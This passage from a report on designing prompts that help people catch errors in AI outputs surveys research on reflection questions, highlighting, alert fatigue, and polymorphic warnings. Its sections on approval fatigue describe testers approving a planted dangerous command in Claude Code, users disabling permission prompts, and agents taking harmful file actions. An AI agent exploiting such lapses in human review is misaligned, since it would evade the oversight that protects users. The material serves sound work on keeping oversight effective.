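Even the significant difference is less certain than it looks. The published figures match a test that treated 285 judgements as independent, but those judgements came from 95 people who each reviewed three flawed plans. If judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, which is again only a guess, the p-value would rise from 0.008 to about 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 threshold.

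The paper's statistical model accounts for repeated judgements, but it seems to have the outcome backwards. It gives an accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for both questions, 52% for no question and 58% for what-if. If these are really rates of inaccurate feedback, accuracy was 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, which puts the groups in the same order as the raw results. The paper also interprets the assumptions group's low figure as fewer mistakes. On that reading, the assumptions group was 19 points more accurate than the group with no question, but the paper reports this difference as significant in one place (p = 0.002) and not significant in another (p = 0.33).

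Asking both questions brought no measurable benefit over asking one. People who got both ranked second for accuracy and didn't differ significantly from any other group. They reported more mental demand than people who got only the assumptions question, though this effect was also small (r = 0.12, on a similar scale). Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the second question may have divided people's attention. Overall workload didn't differ significantly among the four groups.

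### Why the assumptions question may have worked better

The trial can't show whether people who got the assumptions question did better because they thought about assumptions or because their prompt was more specific. The language model GPT-4o wrote a separate list of possible assumptions for each step of each plan, so these people read specific claims about the plan, some of which may have hinted at the error. In a warm-up task about a library notice, for example, one option was that dramatic, promotional language suits such notices. The what-if question had the same wording every time, and "No impact" was an acceptable answer.

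The what-if question may also have drawn attention away from the errors. One flawed plan was missing a step, which nobody could select as the most critical because it wasn't on the list. Another had irrelevant extra steps, which few people would call critical. Someone could write a thoughtful answer about a sound step and conclude that the plan was fine. This is speculation, because the researchers didn't design the trial to compare types of error.

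Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people as they worked. Seven of them looked at the source material only after the AI had produced its plan and draft. People often went back to the source while answering either kind of question. One participant had skimmed the draft about the productivity app and didn't know how to start checking it. The assumptions question led this person to a step where the AI seemed to need information that wasn't in the reviews.

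If the benefit comes from returning to the source, the analyst's tool could skip the question about assumptions and open the contract. Asking about assumptions is more useful when nobody knows which part of the source matters. For example, the analyst might realise the AI has assumed the original contract is still in force, and then look for an amendment.

### Marking possible errors

A tool can also mark the passages that may be wrong. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes a field experiment in which 140 research professionals at the consulting firm Accenture used ChatGPT outputs to write two executive summaries within 70 hours. One group got unmarked text. A second got highlighting for possible errors and omissions, and a third also got highlighting for correct text.

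Full highlighting helped people detect errors and omissions but slowed them down. Highlighting only errors and omissions gave the best balance of accuracy and time, as MIT Sloan also reports. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a gain in accuracy without a significant increase in time, presumably from this partial highlighting.

This is encouraging because the participants were professionals doing something close to their normal work. But Chakraborty is an Accenture executive writing about a tool associated with his company. He gives no detection rates, and he doesn't say how often the highlighting was wrong or what happened to the errors it left unmarked.

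Unmarked errors matter because people may assume that unmarked text is correct. Without highlighting, the analyst catches 30% of errors. Suppose that with highlighting she catches 90% of marked errors but only 10% of unmarked ones, because she checks unmarked text less carefully.

| Wrong summaries in which the tool marks the error (of 20) | Marked errors caught | Unmarked errors caught | Total caught |
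|---|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | – | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 11.6 |

With these invented rates, a tool that marks 12 of the 20 errors nearly doubles the number she catches, while one that marks only four slightly reduces it. A trial of highlighting should therefore plant some errors that the tool marks and some that it doesn't, and report a detection rate for each group. It should also count false alarms, since she might reject a correct figure just because the tool marked it.

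Highlighting text as correct is also risky, because if the tool marks a wrong notice period as correct, she may skip the figure she needs to check. It would be safer for the tool to link such figures to their clauses instead of highlighting them.

### A chatbot that answers with questions

Chen and Gero tested a more extreme design, a chatbot that replied only with questions. It was one of six versions meant to keep users involved:

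- The chatbot replied only with Socratic questions.
- Users had to draft their own answer before the chatbot replied.
- Users had to write at least 20 words, and the reply was about half as long as their message.
- Each reply was one sentence long.
- Users could read the reply only while holding down four keys at the corners of the keyboard.
- The reply disappeared after 15 seconds, and users had to move a slider to see it again.

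The 24 participants used each version once to write a paragraph of 50 to 80 words on a general topic such as nuclear power. They also wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI.

Compared with the ordinary chatbot, all six versions increased workload, took longer, and made people feel that the writing was more their own. People needed about 6.1 minutes per paragraph with the questions-only chatbot and 3.2 minutes with the ordinary one. On average, every version was slower than writing without AI.

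People who wrote with the questions-only chatbot had an average score of about 0.78 out of 1 for recalling what they wrote, against 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 without AI. This suggests they did more of the thinking themselves than people did with the ordinary chatbot. But the study didn't test whether they caught errors, and there are few errors to catch when a chatbot makes no claims. The analyst would have to read the contract and write the summary herself, and the chatbot's questions would slow her down.

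These questions are probably more useful to someone still forming an opinion than to someone who needs a fact. One participant found the questions helpful for critical thinking. Another, who already had an argument and wanted information to support it, was frustrated to get more questions.

To reach the 20-word minimum, one participant added long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. A designer who asks the analyst to "explain why this summary is correct" can expect similar padding. If the tool instead asks the analyst to type the notice period from the clause, it can compare her answer with the summary and reject meaningless text.

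### Why user ratings are a poor way to choose

In the trial by Ghosh and colleagues, people rated the combination of the assumptions and what-if questions significantly more helpful than either the assumptions question (r = 0.17) or the what-if question (r = 0.10) alone, although the combination didn't measurably improve their accuracy. The helpfulness ratings of the two single questions didn't differ significantly, but the trial's summary states that users found the what-if question more helpful, even though the assumptions question worked better.

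A company that chose the highest-rated prompt would therefore pick the longest one, with no evidence that it helps people catch more errors. People may rate a prompt by how thorough it makes them feel, and two questions feel more thorough than one. They also can't lower their rating for errors they missed, because they don't know about them.

The way researchers ask for opinions matters too. In the main trial, each person saw only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. The 12 people interviewed tried the assumptions question, the what-if question and no question. Six preferred the assumptions question and four the what-if question. Twelve people are too few to be good evidence of what most users want, but their answers don't support the idea that users prefer the what-if question.

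Chen and Gero found a similar inconsistency. Having to draft an answer first raised people's immediate sense of ownership by only about one point on a five-point scale, less than most of the other versions did. But when the researchers later asked which version had given them the greatest sense of ownership, drafting first was the second most common choice. Drafting first did not improve their recall.

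In the Accenture experiment, people with and without highlighting gave similar answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Chakraborty interprets this as a sign that they kept overestimating their ability to spot errors, but similar answers alone don't show that. The highlighting may have pointed out errors without teaching people to find them on their own, in which case they were right to report no difference.

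A company can still use ratings to choose among prompts that have already improved detection, at an acceptable false alarm rate, in a seeded-error trial. If it asks for ratings first, it may discard the best prompt before testing it.

### Three prompts for the contract analyst

The three prompts below range from vague to specific. No trial has compared them, so the table shows only which errors each could reveal if the analyst answered honestly.

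| Prompt | An error it could reveal | An error it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| "AI summaries can contain mistakes. Please check this one carefully." | The summary gives an end date that falls before the start date | The summary gives 30 days' notice and the contract gives 90 |
| "What does this summary assume about the contract? Could another clause or an amendment change any of these terms?" | The AI took the notice period from the original contract, but an amendment changed it | The AI misread the liability cap in a clause that nobody amended |
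| "Clause 14 is open beside this message. Type the notice period it gives." | The summary gives 30 days and clause 14 gives 90 | An amendment replaced clause 14, or the summary leaves out automatic renewal |

The first prompt covers every error in principle, but the analyst has to find each one herself. The second requires her to know what can change a contract, so it will help an experienced analyst more than a new one. The third needs the least skill but depends most on the tool. If the tool opens the wrong clause, she may copy a wrong figure and feel sure it is right.

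The company should look at the AI's past errors before it picks a specific prompt. If 12 of the 20 wrong summaries have a wrong notice period, five have a wrong liability cap and three leave out a renewal term, asking for the notice period every time could reveal up to 12 errors. Alternating between the notice period and the cap would vary the wording, but it would reveal only eight or nine.

Asking for both figures on every contract could reveal up to 17 errors. At 20 seconds per clause, this would take about 67 minutes for 100 contracts, twice as long as asking for one figure. Combined questions had disappointing results in the trial by Ghosh and colleagues, but asking for both figures may still work because copying two figures takes much less thought than answering two open questions about a plan. To catch the three missing renewal terms, the tool would also have to ask whether the contract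 renews automatically and open the clause that would say so.

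## Why repeated prompts stop working

An analyst who gets a check prompt with every AI contract summary will see the same message 100 times in a batch of 100. She may open the notice clause for the first ten summaries and dismiss the message for the last ten. Some of the clearest figures on this kind of decline come from approval prompts.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of how people respond to these requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through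 each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused it early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Repetition within the session can't fully explain the approvals, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. If that rate had held throughout, about 179 testers would have refused instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved. Some testers may have learned to click through such requests in their own work, or may not have understood the command.

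In ordinary use of Claude Code, people rejected 3% of single permission requests but 39% of the plans it proposed, so they evidently don't accept everything it shows them. But a plan contains more to disagree with, and someone who rejects one may just want a different design. Most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

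Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that people approved 93% of requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The share of rejected requests fell from 7% in that post to 3% in the later one. People may have become less careful, but the tool may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the two posts may have counted different requests.

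The study has several weaknesses as evidence about repetition. Anthropic published it to argue for auto mode, its automated alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at stake. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the researchers randomised the command's position. If they didn't, the testers who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

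The post also gives no false alarm rate. Testers early in a session might have refused 3% of safe commands, the same share of requests that people reject in ordinary use. With a detection rate of 17%, their sensitivity (d') would then be about 0.9. If testers late in a session refused only 0.5% of safe commands, a detection rate of 5% would give the same d'. In that case, they would have become more reluctant to refuse anything, but no worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

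The programmer Simon Willison (2026) finds the general conclusion convincing. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he writes that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't make them behave safely, but he points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

The figures may not apply to prompts that ask for more than permission. A tester could answer an approval prompt with one click, but a check prompt that asks the analyst to type a number from the clause takes some work every time. That work might hold her attention for longer, or it might annoy her sooner. Nobody seems to have studied reflection prompts for long enough to know how quickly they lose their effect.

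### Repeated alerts in medicine

Doctors have faced a similar problem for decades. Prescribing software warns them about drug interactions and allergies, and patient records remind them about vaccines and tests. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts that 112 clinicians received over three and a half years at community health centres in and around New York City. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

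Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. At that rate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would accept 14% at four. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. However, acceptance wasn't lower among clinicians who saw more patients, and it didn't decline over time for six newly introduced reminders.

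Other studies did find a decline. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. The review *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* describes a slower change at two large medical centres. Doctors there overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013, although the alerts and the doctors may have changed in those nine years.

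The number of alerts in a single shift may matter too. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of nurses in British hospitals. Nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than ten. But busy wards may have both more alerts and more distracted nurses, so the alerts may not have caused the difference.

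Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites estimates that 85% to 99.4% of alarms in clinical settings are invalid. At those rates, a nurse who ignores an alarm is usually right. Acceptance rates therefore measure how often people act on alerts, but not how many real dangers they miss.

### Four causes of the same click

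An analyst who presses "accept" without looking may have become habituated to the prompt. Experiments with computer security warnings have found that people pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times. By the fiftieth AI summary, the analyst may barely notice the prompt, even if it helped her catch an error an hour earlier.

Fatigue comes from the total amount of work, not from one particular message, so a person checking AI summaries reads everything less carefully late in the afternoon, including summaries that have no prompt.

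She may also have learned that the prompts rarely matter. If she has opened 40 clauses and the summary was right every time, she has some reason to expect the next one to be right too. Conklin and colleagues call this inference rational for someone whose alerts have mostly been false, but catastrophic when an alert is true.

Finally, accepting may have become a habit. After hundreds of clicks in the same place, she clicks without thinking when the prompt appears, even though she would agree that checking is worthwhile. Typing an answer can become a habit too. She might copy "30 days" from the summary without looking at the clause, and the tool would let the error through because her figure matched the summary.

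These causes are hard to tell apart while the analyst keeps doing the same work with the same prompt, but they should have different effects when something changes. The table lists these expected effects, which are based on the usual psychological descriptions of each cause, not on results from AI review tools.

| Cause | After a rest | If the prompt looks different | If more outputs are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
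| Habituation | Attention returns, at least partly | Attention returns until the new look is familiar | Little change if the prompt looks the same |
| Fatigue | Attention returns | Little change | Little change |
| Learning that prompts rarely matter | Little change | Little change, unless she thinks it is a new kind of prompt | Attention returns once she finds out about the errors |
| Routine answer | Mostly continues | Continues if the same click still works | Continues at first, even if she knows about the errors |

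A company could use these differences to find out why a prompt has stopped working. If the analyst checks carefully on Monday morning but carelessly by noon, the likely cause is fatigue or habituation. Redesigning the noon prompt would help tell the two apart, since a new design should restore her attention if she has habituated but not if she is tired. If she is just as careless on Monday morning, she has probably learned to expect correct summaries or formed a routine.

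Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians with more patients accepted as many reminders as those with fewer, which counts against fatigue, although the number of patients per year is a poor measure of how tired someone is at a given moment. Clinicians accepted repeated reminders less often, which fits both habituation and learning, because repeated reminders seldom contain new information. Their response to new reminders stayed steady, which counts against habituation, unless they had become used to how reminders look before these six appeared. The decline in Anthropic's study is compatible with all four causes.

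Predictability contributes to habituation, learning and routine answers. A prompt that always looks the same encourages habituation. When the output is nearly always right, people learn to expect that. When the same button always dismisses the message, pressing it can become routine. Changing only the prompt's colour therefore leaves most of the problem in place, because people can still expect the output to be right and press the same button. Predictability doesn't cause fatigue, and a familiar prompt may even take less effort to read.

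### Why people miss more errors when errors are rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. The baggage-screening task mentioned earlier is an example. This rare-target effect seems to occur mostly because people shift their criterion, requiring more evidence before they report a target.

Without a prompt, the analyst catches 30% of wrong summaries and rejects 5% of correct ones. If errors became rarer and her threshold for rejecting a summary rose by half a standard deviation (an invented figure), she would catch 15% of wrong summaries and reject 1.6% of correct ones, with her d' unchanged at 1.12.

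A more accurate AI can thus make each remaining error more likely to get through, though the company would still be better off. If the AI improved from 20 wrong summaries in 100 to five, and the analyst's detection rate fell from 30% to 15%, she would miss about four errors instead of 14. But a prompt that worked well with the old AI might seem to have stopped working because errors had become rarer.

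The rare-target effect may also explain part of the decline in Anthropic's study. A tester who had seen 50 safe requests had more evidence that dangerous ones were rare than a tester who had seen five. Expecting a safe command may be enough to make people overlook a dangerous one, even if they haven't decided that reading the requests is a waste of time.

### When ignoring a prompt makes sense

Sometimes people ignore a prompt because paying attention to it costs more than it saves. Say that attention takes the analyst 20 seconds, a missed error costs 30 minutes (1,800 seconds) to put right, and attention raises her detection rate by 50 percentage points. If p is the share of prompted outputs that are wrong, each act of attention saves on average

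p × 0.50 × 1,800 = 900p seconds

This is more than 20 seconds only when p is more than 20 ÷ 900, or about 2.2%.

In the analyst's current batch, 20% of the summaries are wrong, so a 20-second check saves her an average of 180 seconds. If a better AI got only 1% wrong, the same check would save an average of nine seconds, and ignoring the prompt would be more efficient.

More generally, the break-even error rate is

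cost of attention ÷ (gain in detection × cost of a missed error)

Small changes to the prompt or the job can move it a long way.

| Situation | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| The example above | 2.2% |
| The clause opens automatically, so attention takes 5 seconds | 0.6% |
| The prompt is vague and raises detection by only 10 points | 11% |
| A missed error costs 10 hours | 0.1% |
| A missed error costs the company 30 minutes, but only 3 of them are the analyst's | 22% |

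The last row describes a common situation at work. The analyst spends the 20 seconds, while somebody else deals with most of the consequences of a wrong notice period. With 20% of summaries wrong, her attention saves the company nine times as much time as it takes, but saves her slightly less time than it takes. Telling her that errors are expensive won't change this unless her employer gives her time to check or rewards her for what she catches.

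The calculation leaves out false alarms. If paying attention also made her reject an extra 2% of correct summaries, and each false alarm took six minutes, the break-even rate in the first row would rise to 3.0%.

Some prompts give people so little information that paying attention hardly helps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about AI agents, tools that plan and carry out several actions, and found that users' review of those actions was a contributing factor in 105 reports. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompts were uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine but gives no information about the code inside. If reading a prompt doesn't help people recognise a harmful action, it isn't worth the time, however often the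 agent makes mistakes.

People also have to guess the error rate, and they are likely to guess too low. If 5% of summaries are wrong and the analyst catches 30% of those errors but never hears about the rest, she will see errors in only 1.5% of summaries. She would conclude that checking isn't worth the effort, even though the true error rate is more than twice the rate at which checking becomes worthwhile. The less she checks, the fewer errors she finds, so the AI seems even more reliable.

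A run of correct outputs is weaker evidence of an AI's reliability than it seems. If each output has a 2.2% chance of containing an error, someone who checks 50 outputs and never misses an error still has about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

### What people who oversee AI agents report

If people make roughly this trade-off, they should be more attentive when mistakes are serious or likely, and less attentive when a tool has proved reliable. Interviews with people who use coding agents support this, with some exceptions.

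In July and August 2025, researchers at Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that these developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. One approved every line of code for serious software because colleagues would rely on them to know what it did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The developers rarely watched an agent work. They often gave it small tasks and reviewed the results, and some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

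These accounts fit the break-even calculation. They also cast doubt on the idea that repetition must have worn people down, because someone who never intended to watch the agent can't have lost interest in watching it. But the interviews provide little evidence about habituation or routine answers, because people can't describe a prompt they didn't notice.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked more directly about permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The answers contain some support for each cause:

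- 76.6% checked requests more carefully when the agent wanted to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 70.1% watched the agent more closely when the task was important or risky. This is what people would do if they weighed the costs.
- 31.8% paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably, which fits learning.
- 33.6% had become less careful about requests over time, which fits habituation, learning or a routine.
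- 20.6% approved requests by default. Some may do this without thinking, and others as a deliberate policy.
- 42.1% sometimes skipped the agent's explanation of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. This could be habituation or learning, and the interviewee may not know which. Another approved requests because they were rushing to deliver something. Losing 20 seconds of attention matters more under time pressure, and the break-even calculation can account for that too. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure, so a tool shouldn't take them as evidence that the user wants to approve such actions in future.

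A larger survey fits less well with the idea that people weigh the risks. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among the rest. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers.

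Both results should have gone the other way if knowing about the risks made people careful. The reason may be that heavy users hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, but the first difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps hearing about incidents elsewhere doesn't change people's estimate of the risk in their own work, or perhaps people approve actions out of habit even though they know the risk. People who are careful in one part of the job also aren't necessarily careful in another. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review.

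A laboratory study suggests that attention can fade quickly after a mistake. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent error, meaning one that the automatic checks missed. In two others, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. People fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after one of these visible failures, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

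A person who weighed the evidence carefully wouldn't relax so much after one correct result. But only six people had a correct task in between, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, so the true difference may be much smaller.

The same study offers some evidence that feedback helps. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round of tasks. After being shown how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but they should have got worse if fatigue had been the main problem. Their confidence did not fall in the second round, so the feedback seems to have changed how they checked more than how confident they were.

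The reasons prompts stop working may also change over months of use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI wears down the skills people need to oversee it. If the analyst forgets how an amendment can change a notice period, she will catch fewer errors even when she is paying attention, and neither rest nor a redesigned prompt will restore what she knew. The argument is based on research on automation, not on measurements of people who answer prompts.

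### Signs of decline in usage logs

When errors are rare, the approval rate is a poor measure of how well people catch them. Suppose an analyst checks 1,000 summaries, 20 of them wrong, and rejects 5% of the correct ones. If she catches 60% of the errors, she accepts 939 summaries. If she catches only 30%, she accepts 945. She now misses 14 errors instead of eight, but her approval rate has risen only from 93.9% to 94.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

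A useful warning sign is that reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. For example, a reviewer's median time between the prompt and the decision might fall from 25 seconds to seven over two months. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though part of this difference may be the time it took to fix the code. Their confidence was a much worse guide, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the error.

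Shorter reviews can also mean that the analyst has learned where to look, so the company should check for several signs together and consider an innocent explanation for each.

| Sign | What may have happened | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reviews, same approval rate | She is reading less | She has become faster with practice |
| Long contracts take no more time than short ones | She isn't reading either | The tool opens the right clause |
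| She opens fewer contracts | She accepts summaries on sight | She opens only the ones she doubts |
| She types the summary's wrong figure when asked for the clause's | She is copying from the summary | The clause is easy to misread |
| She answers many prompts within a few seconds of each other | She is clearing a queue | She reviewed the summaries first and answered afterwards |
| She turns on "don't ask again" | She wants to avoid the prompt | She has excluded only safe cases |

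If a reviewer needs at least five seconds to find and read the notice period, the share of decisions she makes in under five seconds is a simple measure of how often she can't have checked it. A rise in this share is more informative than a fall in her average review time, because a few very long reviews can keep the average high even when many are short.

Logs should also include the settings people use to avoid prompts, since someone who has switched a prompt off no longer appears in its approval rate. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, and the share of users with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts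 turned off.

Counting responses per prompt can suggest a decline that hasn't happened. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* compares the 19 weeks before and after an alert was redesigned. The alert went from appearing 1.12 times per patient to 4.92 times, while staff clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods. Clicks per 100 alerts therefore fell from about 60 to about 14, even though staff used the link just as often for each patient. Similarly, the analyst's checking should be measured by how many contracts she checks, not how many prompts she acts on. If the tool shows her three prompts for a contract and she opens it after one of them, she has acted on only a third of the prompts but has still opened the contract.

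Seeded errors can help explain the other signs when they are ambiguous. If an analyst's reviews have become shorter but she still catches as many seeded errors as before, she has probably become more efficient. If she catches fewer, comparing her with analysts who work without the prompt can show whether the prompt has lost its effect or something else has changed.

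## How to keep prompts working over weeks and months

If people ignore a prompt because it appears too often, always looks the same and rarely helps them find an error, a designer can try to change each of these. Most of the evidence comes from computer security warnings and airport X-ray screening. Nobody seems to have tested these remedies over weeks with people who check AI outputs.

### Fewer prompts, aimed at risky outputs

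The simplest remedy is to show the prompt less often. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) summarises two online experiments by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues on whether people notice when a familiar dialog box changes. In one, after people had seen the box many times in quick succession, only 14% immediately noticed the new message. The other compared four frequencies, and showing the box more often cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third.

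However, showing fewer prompts leaves more outputs without one. In a hypothetical example, a better AI writes 200 contract summaries for the analyst, and 8 are wrong. She catches 20% of errors without a prompt and 50% with a prompt that is rare enough for her to read. If every summary has a prompt, she clicks through most of the prompts and catches 25%.

| Summaries with a prompt | Errors caught with a prompt | Errors caught without one | Total caught |
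|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8 × 20% = 1.60 | 1.60 |
| All 200 | 8 × 25% = 2.00 | – | 2.00 |
| A random 40 | 1.6 × 50% = 0.80 | 6.4 × 20% = 1.28 | 2.08 |
| The riskiest 40, with 60% of the errors | 4.8 × 50% = 2.40 | 3.2 × 20% = 0.64 | 3.04 |

Prompting her on a random fifth of the summaries catches about as many errors as prompting her on all of them, with 160 fewer interruptions. Prompting her on the riskiest fifth catches about one more. If she spends 20 seconds on each of those 40 prompts, she spends 13 minutes in total and catches 1.44 more errors than she would with no prompts, which is about nine minutes per additional error. Prompting her on every summary catches only 0.4 more errors than no prompts, so even if she dismissed each prompt in five seconds, she would spend about 42 minutes per additional error.

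The company needs a way to tell which summaries are risky. It could review its past errors and might find, for example, that many came from contracts with amendments or two notice periods. Asking the AI how sure it is may work less well. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, an essay on the people who supervise AI, Hallsworth argues that language models are often bad at recognising their own mistakes and that their statements of confidence are closer to improvisation.

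However the company ranks summaries by risk, it should check a random sample of both the risky and the supposedly safe ones. If the fifth ranked riskiest contains only a fifth of the errors, the ranking is no better than picking at random.

### When a missing prompt looks like approval

An analyst who gets prompts only on risky summaries may assume the others are safe. Suppose she then catches only 10% of the errors in summaries without a prompt, down from 20%. With prompts on a random fifth of summaries, she would catch 1.44 errors, fewer than with no prompts at all. With prompts on the riskiest fifth, she would catch 2.72, still the best result.

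With this side effect, prompting on a fifth of the summaries is better than not prompting at all only if that fifth contains more than 25% of the errors, and better than prompting on every summary only if it contains more than 37.5%. A mediocre risk ranking could therefore be worse than no prompts.

Research on misinformation has found a similar side effect, known as the implied truth effect. When only some false headlines carry a warning, people find the unmarked ones more believable.

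The analyst may also miss a larger share of the errors in summaries without a prompt because errors are rarer there, even if the analyst never consciously takes a missing prompt to mean a summary is safe. In the example, 4% of all summaries are wrong, but only 2% of those without a prompt are. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* gives one reason, which is that they look at fewer objects in each image before they decide. The analyst might likewise read fewer lines of a summary that has no prompt.

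Neither kind of evidence shows how large the drop would be for AI outputs, so the fall to 10% is a guess. A company can measure it by planting errors in summaries that have no prompt and comparing the results with those of analysts who never get prompts.

It could also reduce the side effect by adding some random prompts, for example 30 on the riskiest summaries and 10 on randomly chosen others. The analyst could then infer less from a missing prompt. Telling her that some summaries without a prompt contain errors might help too, but she will probably stop noticing the message if it is always on the screen.

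### Changing how the prompt looks

Security researchers call a warning that changes its appearance polymorphic. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) found that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling after that. Activity fell less with repetition when the warning's appearance changed.

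Vance and colleagues then followed people for longer. In their first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner once a day for five days while a device tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 40 computer warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the rest switched between four versions: one with a symbol, one with a red background, one that jiggled and one that zoomed in.

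People's eyes rested on an average of 9.1 places on a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention fell more slowly for warnings that varied than for those that stayed the same. It recovered somewhat overnight for both kinds, but not enough to make up for the decline, and the recovery was no larger for the varying warnings.

The second experiment measured what people did. For three working weeks, 102 students chose and installed three apps a day on their own Android phones, from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as permission to delete their photos, and had tested them on those four. The students saw about five warnings per day, and just over a third included a risky permission.

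| Share of risky apps rejected | At the start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning always looked the same | 87% | 55% |
| Warning changed its appearance | 87% | 76% |

Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In the paper's statistical model, the odds of rejecting a risky app fell by about 2.7% with each fixed warning and 1.2% with each varying one. The researchers made 16 versions and switched to a different set of four every four days, so a company shouldn't expect the same result from changing its prompt's colour once.

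The paper doesn't report how often students rejected safe apps, so the varying warnings may have made people more suspicious in general. Another 32 students had dropped out by the end of the first week, and the paper doesn't report which warnings they had been getting. If the varying warnings annoyed the least patient people into leaving, those who stayed would look more careful. Students may also have learned that the warnings didn't matter, because installing a risky app had no bad consequences, but that applied to both groups and doesn't explain why one declined more slowly.

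These results should carry over best to approval prompts. The students could find the danger by reading the warning, just as a developer can find a dangerous command by reading the request to run it. But the evidence the analyst needs for a check prompt is in the contract, so even if a jiggling message gets her to reread "check the notice period", she still has to go and read the clause.

Changing a prompt's appearance also does little to stop people from answering it out of routine. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón in which people ignored a warning less often in risky situations when its buttons changed position at random. New wording may be less effective. Vance and colleagues also cite a study by Sunshine and colleagues in which people remembered their answers to earlier warnings and gave new ones the same answer, even when the risk was different.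 Asking the analyst to type a figure from the clause breaks the routine more reliably than moving the buttons or changing the wording, because the right answer changes with each contract.

Personalising a message may not stop people getting used to it. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week fitness study of 31 people, some of whom watched videos with their own face on the body of someone who exercised well. This group kept outperforming the control group, but its improvement slowed after two weeks. In interviews, participants described getting used to the videos, though some of the motivation seems to have lasted. Exercise is quite different from checking contracts, so this is only weak evidence about prompts.

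### Unpredictable timing and breaks

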